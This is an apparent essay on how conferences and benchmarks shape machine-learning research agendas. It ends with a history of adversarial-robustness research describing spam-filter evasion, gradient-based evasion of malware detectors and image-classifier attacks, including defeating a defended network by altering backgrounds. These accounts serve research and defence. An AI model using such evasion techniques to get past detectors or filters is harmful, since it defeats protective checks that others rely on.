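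Attendees cited 2.4% of their marked papers within two years even without an opportunity to hear the talk. A full opportunity added 1.5 percentage points, roughly one extra citation for every 67 marked papers. For unmarked papers in the same session as a marked one, an opportunity to be in the room added 0.5 points to a baseline of 0.4%. By the researchers' rough calculation, these unplanned encounters produced about 30% of the extra citations.

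These papers were finished and available online, so the talks worked by directing attention, not by improving the papers or giving access to them. That makes the result especially relevant to machine learning, where most people can read a paper long before its author presents it. (The sample itself leans towards human-computer interaction, since two conferences in that area supplied most of the data.)

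The extra citations went mostly to papers on familiar subjects. Teplitskiy and colleagues used a language model's representation of titles and abstracts to measure how close each paper was to the attendee's earlier work. Among marked papers in the closest quarter, an opportunity to hear the talk raised the chance of a citation by 2.7 percentage points. The increase was 0.4 points in the third quarter, indistinguishable from zero, and about 1.0 in the farthest, only weakly significant. For unmarked papers, the effect fell from 1.9 points in the closest quarter to nothing in the farthest.

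On this evidence, a conference helps people find work close to their own that they would otherwise have missed. It does much less to move them to a new subject. A new field could still gain a great deal from this, because its first members often come from different disciplines and do not know that others are working on the same problem. But a two-year citation window would probably miss someone who heard a talk, changed direction and took three years to publish in the new area.

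### Scientists shut out after the First World War

After the First World War, Allied scientists kept colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers out of international conferences for years. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the consequences and, according to *Comments are welcome* (Minondo, 2020), found that citations between Allied and Central scientists fell.

Their study is more relevant to research agendas than the others because they also compared the titles of scientific papers. Titles from the two sides became less alike after 1914. Scientists who had lost contact may have been moving towards different problems, or at least describing their problems in different words.

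Exclusion from conferences was only one part of the break, though. De Leon and McQuillin point out that international journals also took longer to arrive during and after the war, and many scientists on both sides had turned to military work. The study shows what happened when nearly all scientific contact between two large groups broke down, so no one can say how much of the divergence came from missing conferences. At that time, a scientist who missed a meeting might also wait months to learn what people had said there.

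### Newcomers and established researchers

De Leon and McQuillin found that the cancellation most clearly hurt papers by people who had published little or nothing, and papers from outside the ten highest-ranked institutions. Authors with no earlier publications became less likely to receive even one citation, and those with one or two became less likely to receive five or ten. These results are closer to the opposite of what Merton's Matthew effect would suggest, which is that conferences mainly amplify existing reputations and so benefit established researchers most.

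The extra citations these authors gained from a conference came as much from people outside it as from people who attended. De Leon and McQuillin infer a "maturation" effect, in which presenting helped these authors improve or finish their papers. For established authors, a conference did not clearly raise the overall chance of a citation, but it did make people from their own session more likely to cite them, which looks like an advertising effect. These comparisons divide the data into many small groups, so some individual results may be due to chance.

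Other evidence on maturation is mixed. Minondo studied 685 published papers that economists had begun as doctoral students. Papers that received more comments from individual colleagues, or that the author presented at more seminars, ended up in better journals. Conference presentations made no further difference once he had accounted for both. But some of those comments may have come from people the author met at a conference, in which case his method would attribute the conference's effect to the comments.

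Newcomers also seem to gain more collaborators. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied 15 Gordon Research Conferences in biology, which are week-long meetings at remote sites with no parallel sessions. Junior researchers formed 64% more collaborations with other attendees than senior ones did. These meetings usually have 80 to 150 people, so they are closer in size to a workshop than APSA's gathering of about 4,000 is.

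Chai and Freeman also estimated that attending raised collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never worked with any of them, and by 19.5% among people who had. These figures are less reliable than those from the hurricane, because biologists choose whether to apply to a Gordon conference, and people who want collaborators are more likely to go. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from a researcher's experience, distance from the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. The correction works only if these characteristics affect collaboration only through attendance, which is doubtful, especially for experience. Without the correction, the estimated increase for people with no earlier ties was more than tenfold, so the result also depends heavily on the choice of method.

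The finding that newcomers gain most applies only to people who got onto the programme. Rejected newcomers get neither the feedback nor the collaborators. These studies do not compare accepted applicants with rejected ones, or measure the effect of an invited talk or a seat on the programme committee. The advantage that established authors had at APSA was confined to their own session, one of hundreds, whereas a one-day workshop in a single room has only one session, which may include most of the field.

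Organisers can also influence who collaborates by deciding who meets whom. *Lost in the Storm* cites an experiment at Harvard Medical School that assigned researchers at random to small brainstorming sessions. Afterwards, they were 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from the same room than with someone from another one. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) examined four conferences whose organisers assigned people to discussion groups, and found that pairs who went on to collaborate had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who did not. Some of that gap could arise because organisers put people with shared interests together. To test this, the researchers compared the actual schedule of one conference with alternative schedules its organisers could have used, and concluded that the assigned interactions had influenced which teams formed.

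### The missing measurement

None of the studies of modern conferences tests whether a meeting changed its field's agenda. Chai and Freeman come closest. They counted how many subject keywords an attendee's later papers shared with the conference's most common ones. The count was higher for people who already resembled the average attendee, but that would be expected even without a conference. They had a matched group of biologists who did not attend, but they did not report how the two groups compared on subject matter, so the result cannot show that attending moved anyone's research towards the conference's theme.

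It would be hard to detect a change in a field's agenda with the hurricane studies, even with better data on topics, because they compare people who missed a meeting with people who attended another one in the same discipline. Suppose a panel at APSA had persuaded political scientists to adopt a new measure of democracy. Within a year or two, people who had never attended APSA would be using it too, the two groups would look alike, and the estimated effect would be close to zero. This kind of comparison works best for benefits that stay with attendees, such as a co-author, and worst for standards, which matter because they spread to everyone.

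The storm also cancelled just one meeting in a long series, in an established discipline with its own journals, textbooks and other conferences. APSA's programme that year would have covered 52 main themes. Losing one such meeting is very different from never holding the first workshop on a subject with thirty papers. A first workshop could have a much larger effect, as the urn model would predict, or a much smaller one if the same thirty authors already talk online every day.

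A better test would compare whole topics. Some of the workshop proposals that NeurIPS rejects must be nearly as good as the weakest it accepts. Researchers could follow the topics just above and below the cutoff for five years and check whether those that got a workshop were quicker to settle on a common definition or benchmark and slower to abandon it when problems appeared. The comparison would be imperfect because the chairs do not choose on quality alone, and a rejected group can take its proposal to another conference or meet on its own. It would also need several years of proposals, since each topic counts as only one observation.

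## How machine learning came to organise itself around benchmarks and new conferences

Robustness, fairness and AI control all developed within or alongside machine learning. Their researchers learned from it to expect progress to appear as a score on a shared dataset, and they know from its example that a group with a promising idea can start its own conference. The practice of scoring goes back to a US government funding rule of the 1980s. The best-known new conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), began in 2013, the year before the first workshop on fairness.

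### From a funding rule to ImageNet

For decades DARPA gave large grants to a few leading AI researchers and asked for little in return. Its programme managers often could not judge the results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history that DARPA commissioned, in which managers gauged progress from the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at grantees' presentations.

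In 1985, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears had only a small budget for speech recognition, so he proposed a contest. DARPA would choose a task, such as transcribing speech, and test entrants' systems on recordings it had kept from them. Whoever got the most words right would win the grant, and all entrants had to share their methods. This became known as the common task method.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, scoring two entrants by a crude count of correct words. Carnegie Mellon University's system used hand-written rules, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical technique that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively, which settled an argument that had gone on for years.

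Some researchers hated this system, and one complained to the linguist Mark Liberman that it was "like being in first grade again". But outsiders could take part without DARPA money if they accepted the same rules, and a good result improved their chances of getting funding. In a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman wrote that a precaution against fraud had become an extraordinarily effective way to foster technical communication. He thought its most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results.

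Machine learning researchers had held their own workshops since the start of the 1980s, but they lacked good common tests. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, then created the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which let anyone download datasets over the internet. Two of them, Adult and German Credit, later became standard in fairness research. Researchers trained a model on one part of a dataset, tested it on the rest and compared their result with other people's, with no judge or prize.

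The idea was older than DARPA's contests or the repository. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace many of its principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Highleyman also sent his data to other researchers by post. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA's authority and money, which he lacked, with making the practice a norm.

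ImageNet combined a large public dataset with an annual contest, held from 2010 to 2017. Its 1.3 million labelled images were far more than academic researchers had been able to use before. In the 2012 contest, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was close to one that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet was much larger and was trained on graphics cards.

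Conferences therefore adopted benchmarking from DARPA and from researchers who shared data, and then made it much harder to avoid. Organisers began to host contests without DARPA's involvement, often with corporate sponsors. Koch and Peterson say that state-of-the-art results eventually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major venues. By then, reviewers were enforcing a version of DARPA's rule on researchers who had never applied for its funding.

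### What a shared score makes easy

Freiesleben and Zezulka study benchmarks whose creators split the data into training and evaluation examples and rank models on a public leaderboard. The scoring rule assigns an error ℓ to each prediction, and a model's score is the average over the *n* evaluation examples:

error = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction for example *i* and *yᵢ* is the correct answer. This average estimates how the model will do on new cases if the evaluation examples are independent of the model, come from the same source as the new cases and are numerous enough. With 10,000 examples and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so another model that scores 92% is very probably better.

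A shared benchmark lets two groups on different continents compare methods without meeting or agreeing on a theory. An author can show a paper's contribution in one row of a results table, and a reviewer can check it against the rows for earlier methods. Hiring committees and funders can read the same table, so they can easily end up using a ranking of methods to rank researchers.

Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Koch and Peterson describe how tables of final accuracy largely replaced these curves. The tables do not show how much data each method needed, so authors have less reason to reduce it.

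People also tend to conclude more from a benchmark score than it supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that treating ImageNet scores as evidence of progress in image classification requires assuming that the results carry over to other collections of images and that ImageNet's task represents image classification in general. The second assumption can be the main difficulty in a field such as fairness, whose members dispute its central concept.

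Hardt (2025) summarises other objections in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Fixed tests encourage narrow goals, and researchers who compete on the same test for years may fit their models to its quirks. Machine learning researchers also publish their test sets online, although the rules of statistics call for keeping them locked away. Hardt nonetheless concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarks.

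Individual benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The best models now correctly read about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a once-standard test. That is 13 mistakes in 10,000, and the difference between 13 mistakes and 17 could easily be luck. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), which proposes similar contests for science and engineering, treats every such test as temporary and describes how researchers moved on from MNIST to ImageNet and other harder datasets. This limits lock-in to any one dataset, at least where scores approach the maximum. But researchers still rank methods by a single number, because they usually replace a solved benchmark with another benchmark.

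### Who supplies the datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers came to depend on the same few datasets between 2015 and 2020. They used data from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine learning papers by task and dataset, partly by hand and partly automatically.

For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference in use between every pair of datasets, divided by twice the average use. A task scores 0 if researchers use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If 100 uses are split 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 among five datasets, the coefficient is 0.50, and a split of 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 raises it to 0.60.

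The median task had reached 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.113 over the period, slightly more than the difference between those two examples. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

Researchers also borrowed datasets made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 71.9% of the papers that used a dataset relied on one made for a different task. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Yet in the median task across the whole sample, 62.5% of the distinct datasets had been made for that task, so researchers had alternatives but used them less. This looks like lock-in, although some of the neglected datasets may have been small, poorly documented or bad.

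Koch and colleagues examined 43,140 uses of datasets in 26,535 papers to see where the popular datasets came from. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions, mostly Western, accounted for more than half of these uses. The Gini coefficient across institutions exceeded 0.80 in the later years.

Koch and colleagues accept that some of this concentration is healthy. A community has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it measures anything useful, and only a few institutions can collect medical records or logs from self-driving cars. But they suspect there is also a Matthew effect, in which successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain outsized stature. The data are consistent with that, but also with the richest institutions making the best datasets. Koch and colleagues say that determining whether these institutions thereby shape the research agenda was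 beyond the scope of their paper.

NeurIPS had recently opened a separate track for work on datasets and benchmarks, and the study won a best paper award there, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). The organisers used a call for papers and a prize to raise the standing of neglected work. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted it would be enough, because prestige alone does not pay for a large dataset. They wanted substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions.

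### Monoculture and progress

Koch and Peterson make the larger claim that benchmarking led AI research into an "epistemic monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. They draw on interviews, archives and publication data, and follow the field up to 2021. They argue that once publication depends on beating the best score, the safest project is a small improvement to the method that holds it. After 2012 that method was deep learning, and the most dependable way to improve it was to add data and computing power. Large technology companies had the most of both and, in this account, little reason to fund riskier alternatives. Other qualities that researchers had valued, such as simplicity, efficiency and being able to explain a model's decisions, counted for less.

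In Koch and Peterson's publication data, research on deep learning grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly flat. People kept working on the rival methods, but these made up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing field. Benchmarking cannot be the whole cause of this narrowing, because by Koch and Peterson's own account several families of methods had competed under it for about 25 years. One of them gained a lasting advantage only with the help of graphics cards and very large datasets.

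There is also a strong case for benchmarks, and Koch and Peterson make much of it. They say AI's most dramatic progress came after, and largely because, researchers gave up control of their agenda to outside funders and companies. A common score also twice let an unfashionable method win, in speech recognition in 1987 and in computer vision in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. A committee that relied on its members' taste could have kept rejecting deep learning.

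Deep learning's dominance is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, because the reasons for choosing it grew stronger. Nobody knows what the rival methods would have achieved with similar investment, and the same problem arises with the neglected technology in Arthur's model. Koch and Peterson call the question of whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than basic science "unanswerable". The single score is a better candidate for lock-in. DARPA wanted it because its managers could not tell good work from hype. Conferences kept it even though their expert reviewers could weigh several qualities at once, perhaps because reviewers with thousands of submissions to get through also need something quick to check.

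### A new conference for deep learning

In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR as a conference on deep learning. Within a few years it was one of the three most influential machine learning conferences, alongside NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which both date from the 1980s. It accepted 198 papers in 2017 and 3,703 in 2025.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) describes many of ICLR's founders as central contributors to the older conferences, and AlexNet's creators had presented it at NeurIPS in December 2012. ICLR gave this well-connected group its own programme, with reviewers who already thought neural networks were worthwhile. It could also move many people towards an approach together, as Kitcher's laboratory director could.

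Bao and colleagues tested whether the older conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, followed ICLR's topics. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and compared how often ICLR's topics appeared at the other two conferences in the same year. The gap narrowed over the decade. They also found that the 50 topics on which ICLR had been furthest ahead became more common at ICML and NeurIPS after 2013.

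Part of the narrowing may be an artefact, because keyword frequencies fluctuate when a conference is small, as ICLR was at first. The rise of ICLR's characteristic topics at other conferences is more convincing, but it does not show that ICLR caused the change. Bao and colleagues say that the older conferences may have adapted because of what their reviewers selected or because authors submitted the same kinds of work to all three. AlexNet's success also gave everyone a reason to take up deep learning, and we cannot observe how the field would have developed without ICLR.

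The same study followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before 2013. Those who had been more successful, or who worked in established teams, adapted more slowly. Bao and colleagues measured persistence by how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2013, researchers who scored ten points higher published about 0.3 more papers a year, but their citation rank was roughly two percentile points lower. The difference in citations is small and the result is a correlation, but it suggests that a field's status hierarchy can change even while established researchers keep getting papers accepted at its conferences.

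### Leaving one venue for another

A programme committee has less power over an author who can publish elsewhere. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, compared where 4,181 established authors in natural language processing published in 2015–2020 and in 2021–2026. The field's traditional venues are a family of conferences around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

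The share of their papers in the main tracks of the ACL family fell by 19.2 percentage points. The share in Findings, a tier that ACL's organisers added in 2020 for publishable papers that miss the main programme, rose by 14.8 points, and the share in general machine learning venues such as NeurIPS and ICLR rose by 8.6 points. By adding Findings, the organisers may have kept many papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

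The shift was larger among newcomers. Of the researchers who began publishing on language in 2019, 84% placed most of their first three lead-author papers in the ACL family, compared with 74% of those who began in 2024. The share who mostly chose general machine learning venues rose from 5% to 21%. Established authors with the highest citation records were the least likely to leave, so the people with the most influence over a venue may be the last to notice its decline.

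Jurgens finds that authors both took up subjects that suit other venues and sent work on the same subjects to different venues. Changes of subject account for most of the ACL family's decline, while 58% of the gain at general machine learning venues came from authors sending work on a given subject to a new venue.

Citations are probably one reason researchers choose the general venues. Papers there received 75% more citations than closely matched papers in the ACL family, and 118% more when Jurgens compared papers by the same author. He does not claim that the venue caused the difference. Authors may well send their best work to NeurIPS, and comparing papers by the same author does not correct for that.

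Researchers who change venues may find the same agenda at the new one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked 80,814 papers at ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR. Papers with keywords mentioning language models rose from fewer than 340 in 2022, under 4% of that year's total, to 3,720 in 2025, about 19%. Large language models rank among the ten most common topics of the whole period at all five conferences, including CVPR, where they did not appear before 2020.

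The five conferences probably all turned to language models because the models suddenly became useful for nearly everything, and authors who submit to several conferences took the subject with them. Their programme committees are unlikely to have made the same decision independently within three years, and no single venue could have done much to stop the change.

Authors' ability to submit elsewhere therefore limits what one venue can refuse, but they can't escape standards that all the likely alternatives share. A language researcher who leaves ACL for NeurIPS will still have to report benchmark results. Founding a new venue offers more freedom, although ICLR's founders already had the reputations to attract submissions, and they kept the benchmarks on which deep learning was outperforming other methods. A group that wants to change how its field measures success has a harder task, because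 its members may look unproductive by the existing measure.

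## Adversarial robustness to 2018: from security workshops to a standard mathematical game

Computer security researchers began deliberately fooling machine learning systems in 2004 and held several workshops on the subject before deep learning researchers came across the same weakness in 2013. The deep learning researchers made little use of the earlier work, and by 2018 they had settled on their own mathematical game, in which an attacker may change every pixel of an image, but only by a small amount.

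### Spam filters and the first security workshops

Many early spam filters scored a message by adding up weights assigned to its words. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past such a filter with a few changes, such as misspelling the words that counted most heavily against the message or adding words that usually appear in legitimate mail. People could still read the message. Biggio and Roli, who both worked in the field, treat these papers as its beginning in their 2017 history, *Wild Patterns*.

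The first workshop followed three years later. In 2007 NIPS (the name of NeurIPS until 2018) hosted a meeting on machine learning in adversarial environments, which led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. AISec, an annual workshop on AI and security, began in 2008. In 2012 researchers also met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss machine learning for computer security. (Biggio and Roli give the year as 2013.)

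These researchers worked from threat models, which are statements of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker might want to get a single malicious file past a detector, or to make the detector useless to everybody. She might know everything about the system, or only what she can learn by sending it inputs. The changes she can make depend on the application, because spam has to stay readable and a malicious program has to keep working.

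Researchers in this tradition also learned early that surviving a weak attack proves little about a defence. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they knew how. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got through, and they guessed that the detector's complicated, nonlinear decision rule was too hard for an attacker to invert. They then worked with Biggio on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013. Its attack used the gradient, which shows which small changes will lower the detector's score fastest, and it worked against nonlinear detectors, including neural networks.

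Biggio and colleagues already limited the size of the attacker's changes. They required the altered input to stay within a maximum distance of the original and raised that maximum step by step to see how quickly the detector failed. But they wanted the measure of distance to reflect the attacker's effort in each application. For spam, the maximum might be the number of words the attacker could alter before the message lost its meaning. For PDF files, they also barred the attacker from removing content, because doing so is not feasible.

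### The same weakness in deep networks

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a similar weakness in image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were trying to understand what these networks had learned, and had no particular attacker in mind. They searched for the smallest change to a given photograph that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and the changes they found were almost invisible. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, labelled slightly altered photographs of different things as ostriches. An image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including some trained on different data.

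Szegedy and colleagues named these images adversarial examples. Their paper has 13 references, none to the security research. A follow-up a year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), cites no work on spam or malware either. Both papers appeared at ICLR.

Szegedy and colleagues can't fairly be blamed for missing Biggio's attack, which had come out only a few months earlier. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the two discoveries concurrent and says his own earliest record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. The neglect of nine years of work on spam and malware is more significant, and it continued. Biggio and Roli list ideas that deep learning researchers later rediscovered independently, such as attacking a self-built copy of a system when the attacker can't access the original. Biggio and Roli have an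 interest in establishing priority, but researchers on the other side agree with them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) say that the literature on defending against small changes developed mostly without close connections to the earlier security work.

The early workshops therefore had little influence on the much larger literature that appeared after 2013. They had given security researchers a shared vocabulary and a regular place to meet, but the newcomers came from another community with its own conference and questions. Goodfellow attributes the sudden interest to progress in image recognition, not to venues. Until about 2013, he says, image recognition was so unreliable that mistakes surprised nobody. Once networks did as well as people on some benchmarks, it became interesting that an invisible change to an image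 could make them fail.

### The norm-bounded game

Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that would fool a network, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues fixed a limit on the size of the change and looked for the most damaging one within it. Researchers call a change within such a limit a norm-bounded perturbation, where the norm is the mathematical measure of its size. The norm here is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖*δ*‖∞. With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031.

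The defender wants a network that does well even after the attacker has made the worst change the limit allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a single problem:

minimise over *θ*: E[ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where the maximum covers every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's adjustable settings. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network is. The attacker picks the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible within the limit *ε*. The defender picks the *θ* that makes the average of this worst-case loss, written E, as small as possible.

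A linear classifier shows how it works. Suppose each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. One picture of a cat scores 3, which the standard logistic formula converts into a 95% probability of "cat".

The attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every number with a negative weight by the same amount. (This assumes that no pixel is already too close to black or full brightness.) Each change moves the score by less than 0.002, but all 3,072 changes push it in the same direction. The score falls by 4.8, to −1.8, and the probability of "cat" drops to 14%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by less than 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues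 used this kind of reasoning to argue that adversarial examples come from many tiny effects adding up, not from some strange complexity in deep networks.

The defender can respond by choosing other weights. Suppose a second classifier's weights are a quarter of the size and it gives the same picture a score of only 2, or 88%. The attacker can now lower the score by just 1.2, which leaves it at 0.8, or 69%. With the standard logistic loss, the two classifiers compare as follows:

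| | Loss on the original picture | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.05 | 1.97 |
| Second classifier | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A defender in this game picks the second classifier, even though it is less confident on the unaltered picture. A linear classifier with weights *w* and a constant *b* has a worst-case loss of log(1 + exp(*ε*‖*w*‖₁ − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*))), where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and *y* is 1 for a cat and −1 for anything else.

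Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the worst change. Goodfellow and colleagues used a fast but crude method, taking one step of size *ε* along the signs of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps from a random starting point and pulled the image back whenever it went past the limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their best-defended network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images. With a limit of 8/255, it got 56.1% right after the one-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. A defence's score is therefore only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst change, since a better search might lower it further.

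Mądry and colleagues define the formula for any set of allowed changes, so a security researcher could have used it for PDF edits. They trace the mathematics to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards and credit two papers from 2015 with earlier versions for neural networks. The per-pixel limit is narrower, and researchers have given at least three different reasons for it. Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of digital images, which cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, but that argument does not justify a limit of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues wanted the limit to capture which images look alike to people, and they called better measures of similarity an important direction for research. Goodfellow later preferred a third reason, which concerned how to score a network on images that nobody has labelled.

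### The 2017 competition

The first large contest under these rules took place at NIPS 2017. Google Brain announced it in May 2017, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Goodfellow, who had published the per-pixel limit with colleagues about two and a half years before the announcement, was one of the organisers.

Entrants could submit programs that attacked image classifiers or classifiers designed to resist attack. Some attacks aimed to cause any mistake, and others aimed to cause a particular one. The final round had 156 attacks and 107 defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers randomly chose 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 as the limit on how much each pixel value could change. They ran every attack and trimmed the altered images to fit the limit before passing them to the defences, so an attack that cropped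 or rotated a picture would have lost most of its effect.

The competition's main contribution was independent testing. Until then, most researchers had tested their defences against attacks they chose themselves. Kurakin and colleagues point out that a defence may do well against those attacks and fail against one its designer did not anticipate. In the competition, other teams wrote the attacks and had a reason to make them strong. The organisers also kept the 5,000 test images secret.

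The scoring rule matched the game less closely, because the organisers ranked defences by their average accuracy across all the attacks, whereas the formula uses the worst case. The winning team's defence correctly labelled 95% of altered images on average but only 12% under the most damaging attack. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 54%, came 24th. Kurakin and colleagues computed and published these worst-case figures afterwards, but entrants had been competing for the highest average.

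Attackers in the competition also could not see the defences. The winning defence used a neural network to clean up each image before classifying it. According to Kurakin and colleagues, defences of this general kind fail once the attacker knows about them.

The competition did more to raise people's standing than to define the problem. Members of the leading teams became co-authors of the organisers' report. The team that came second in the defence track published its method, which relies on random changes to the image, at ICLR in 2018. Kurakin, the lead organiser, also helped run the next year's *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), along with developers of Foolbox and CleverHans, two libraries of ready-made attacks. A fairly small group was therefore supplying both the contests and much of the software. Kurakin had shown that adversarial examples can work in the physical world, through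 a camera, so the organisers could have chosen a different problem. They chose images like those in ImageNet because they wanted a well-known task for which entrants could reuse existing classifiers.

### A game without a realistic attacker

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the security-motivated papers that proposed defences against small changes to images. They found that well over fifty stated or implied the same rules. The attacker receives an ordinary image chosen at random, may change it only within a norm limit, and wins if the classifier mislabels it.

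This uniformity is partly a result of how Gilmer and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for defences against restricted changes, so they were bound to find restrictions. The survey cannot show what share of all machine learning security research followed these rules, and it explicitly exempts some work on spam, malware and network intrusion. Still, the papers mostly agreed on where the attacker's starting image comes from and how to measure a change, which the selection did not require.

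Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey the rules. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

- An attacker who has to make a change that nobody could notice. They found no convincing example.
- An attacker who can make any change that preserves the content. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will put up with it.
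- An attacker who can use any input that does not look suspicious, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past a face recognition camera while guards are watching.
- An attacker who can use any input with the right payload, as with spam and malware.
- An attacker who can use anything at all, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

The usual examples in the defence papers did not fit the rules either. Perhaps the most common was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which works every time. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind can blow them down.

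Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether the norm measures what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a very large change under the norm. To show how much a limit on the norm leaves out, they tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits, then the strongest defence on that dataset. It had resisted many attacks that changed each pixel by no more than 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues defeated it every time by altering only the background around each digit, which left the digit readable to a person. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, usually within about six tries.

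This experiment counts against treating a good score in the game as evidence of security in general, but not against Mądry and colleagues' result, because they had claimed robustness only within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers either to start from a realistic threat or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes. They accepted that a clear, measurable set of rules had helped to produce all those papers.

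### Goodfellow's defence of the game

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, agreed with much of this. Earlier that year, in a keynote at the Deep Learning Security workshop of the 2018 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, he had called the norm-bounded game a "toy game" that was irrelevant to most practical purposes. But he defended it as a tool for basic research and compared it to the fruit fly in genetics.

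His argument starts from a measurement problem. A real attacker can send a classifier any input, but researchers can score the classifier's answer only if they know the correct one, and paying people to label millions of attack images is slow and expensive. If an altered image stays close enough to one that somebody has already labelled, the correct answer is almost certainly the same, so a computer can do the scoring. On this view, the limit on changes should be as large as possible without letting them turn one kind of object into another, even if the changes are visible.

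This also explains why he favoured the largest change to a single pixel as the measure. In the handwritten digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s), the closest 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart in straight-line distance. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8, although it is still obviously a 4. By that measure, the noisy 4 is further from the original than some 9s are from some 4s. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the noisy 4 is at most 0.3 from the original, while images of different digits are at least 0.76 apart.

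The norm-bounded game is also a useful test, at least when an attacker may make any change that preserves an image's content, because those changes include tiny ones. A network that loses the norm-bounded game will therefore lose the realistic one too. In 2018 defenders were still losing the norm-bounded game on all but the simplest images, so a harder test would have added little. Winning it, however, would not show that a network could resist other changes that preserve the image's content.

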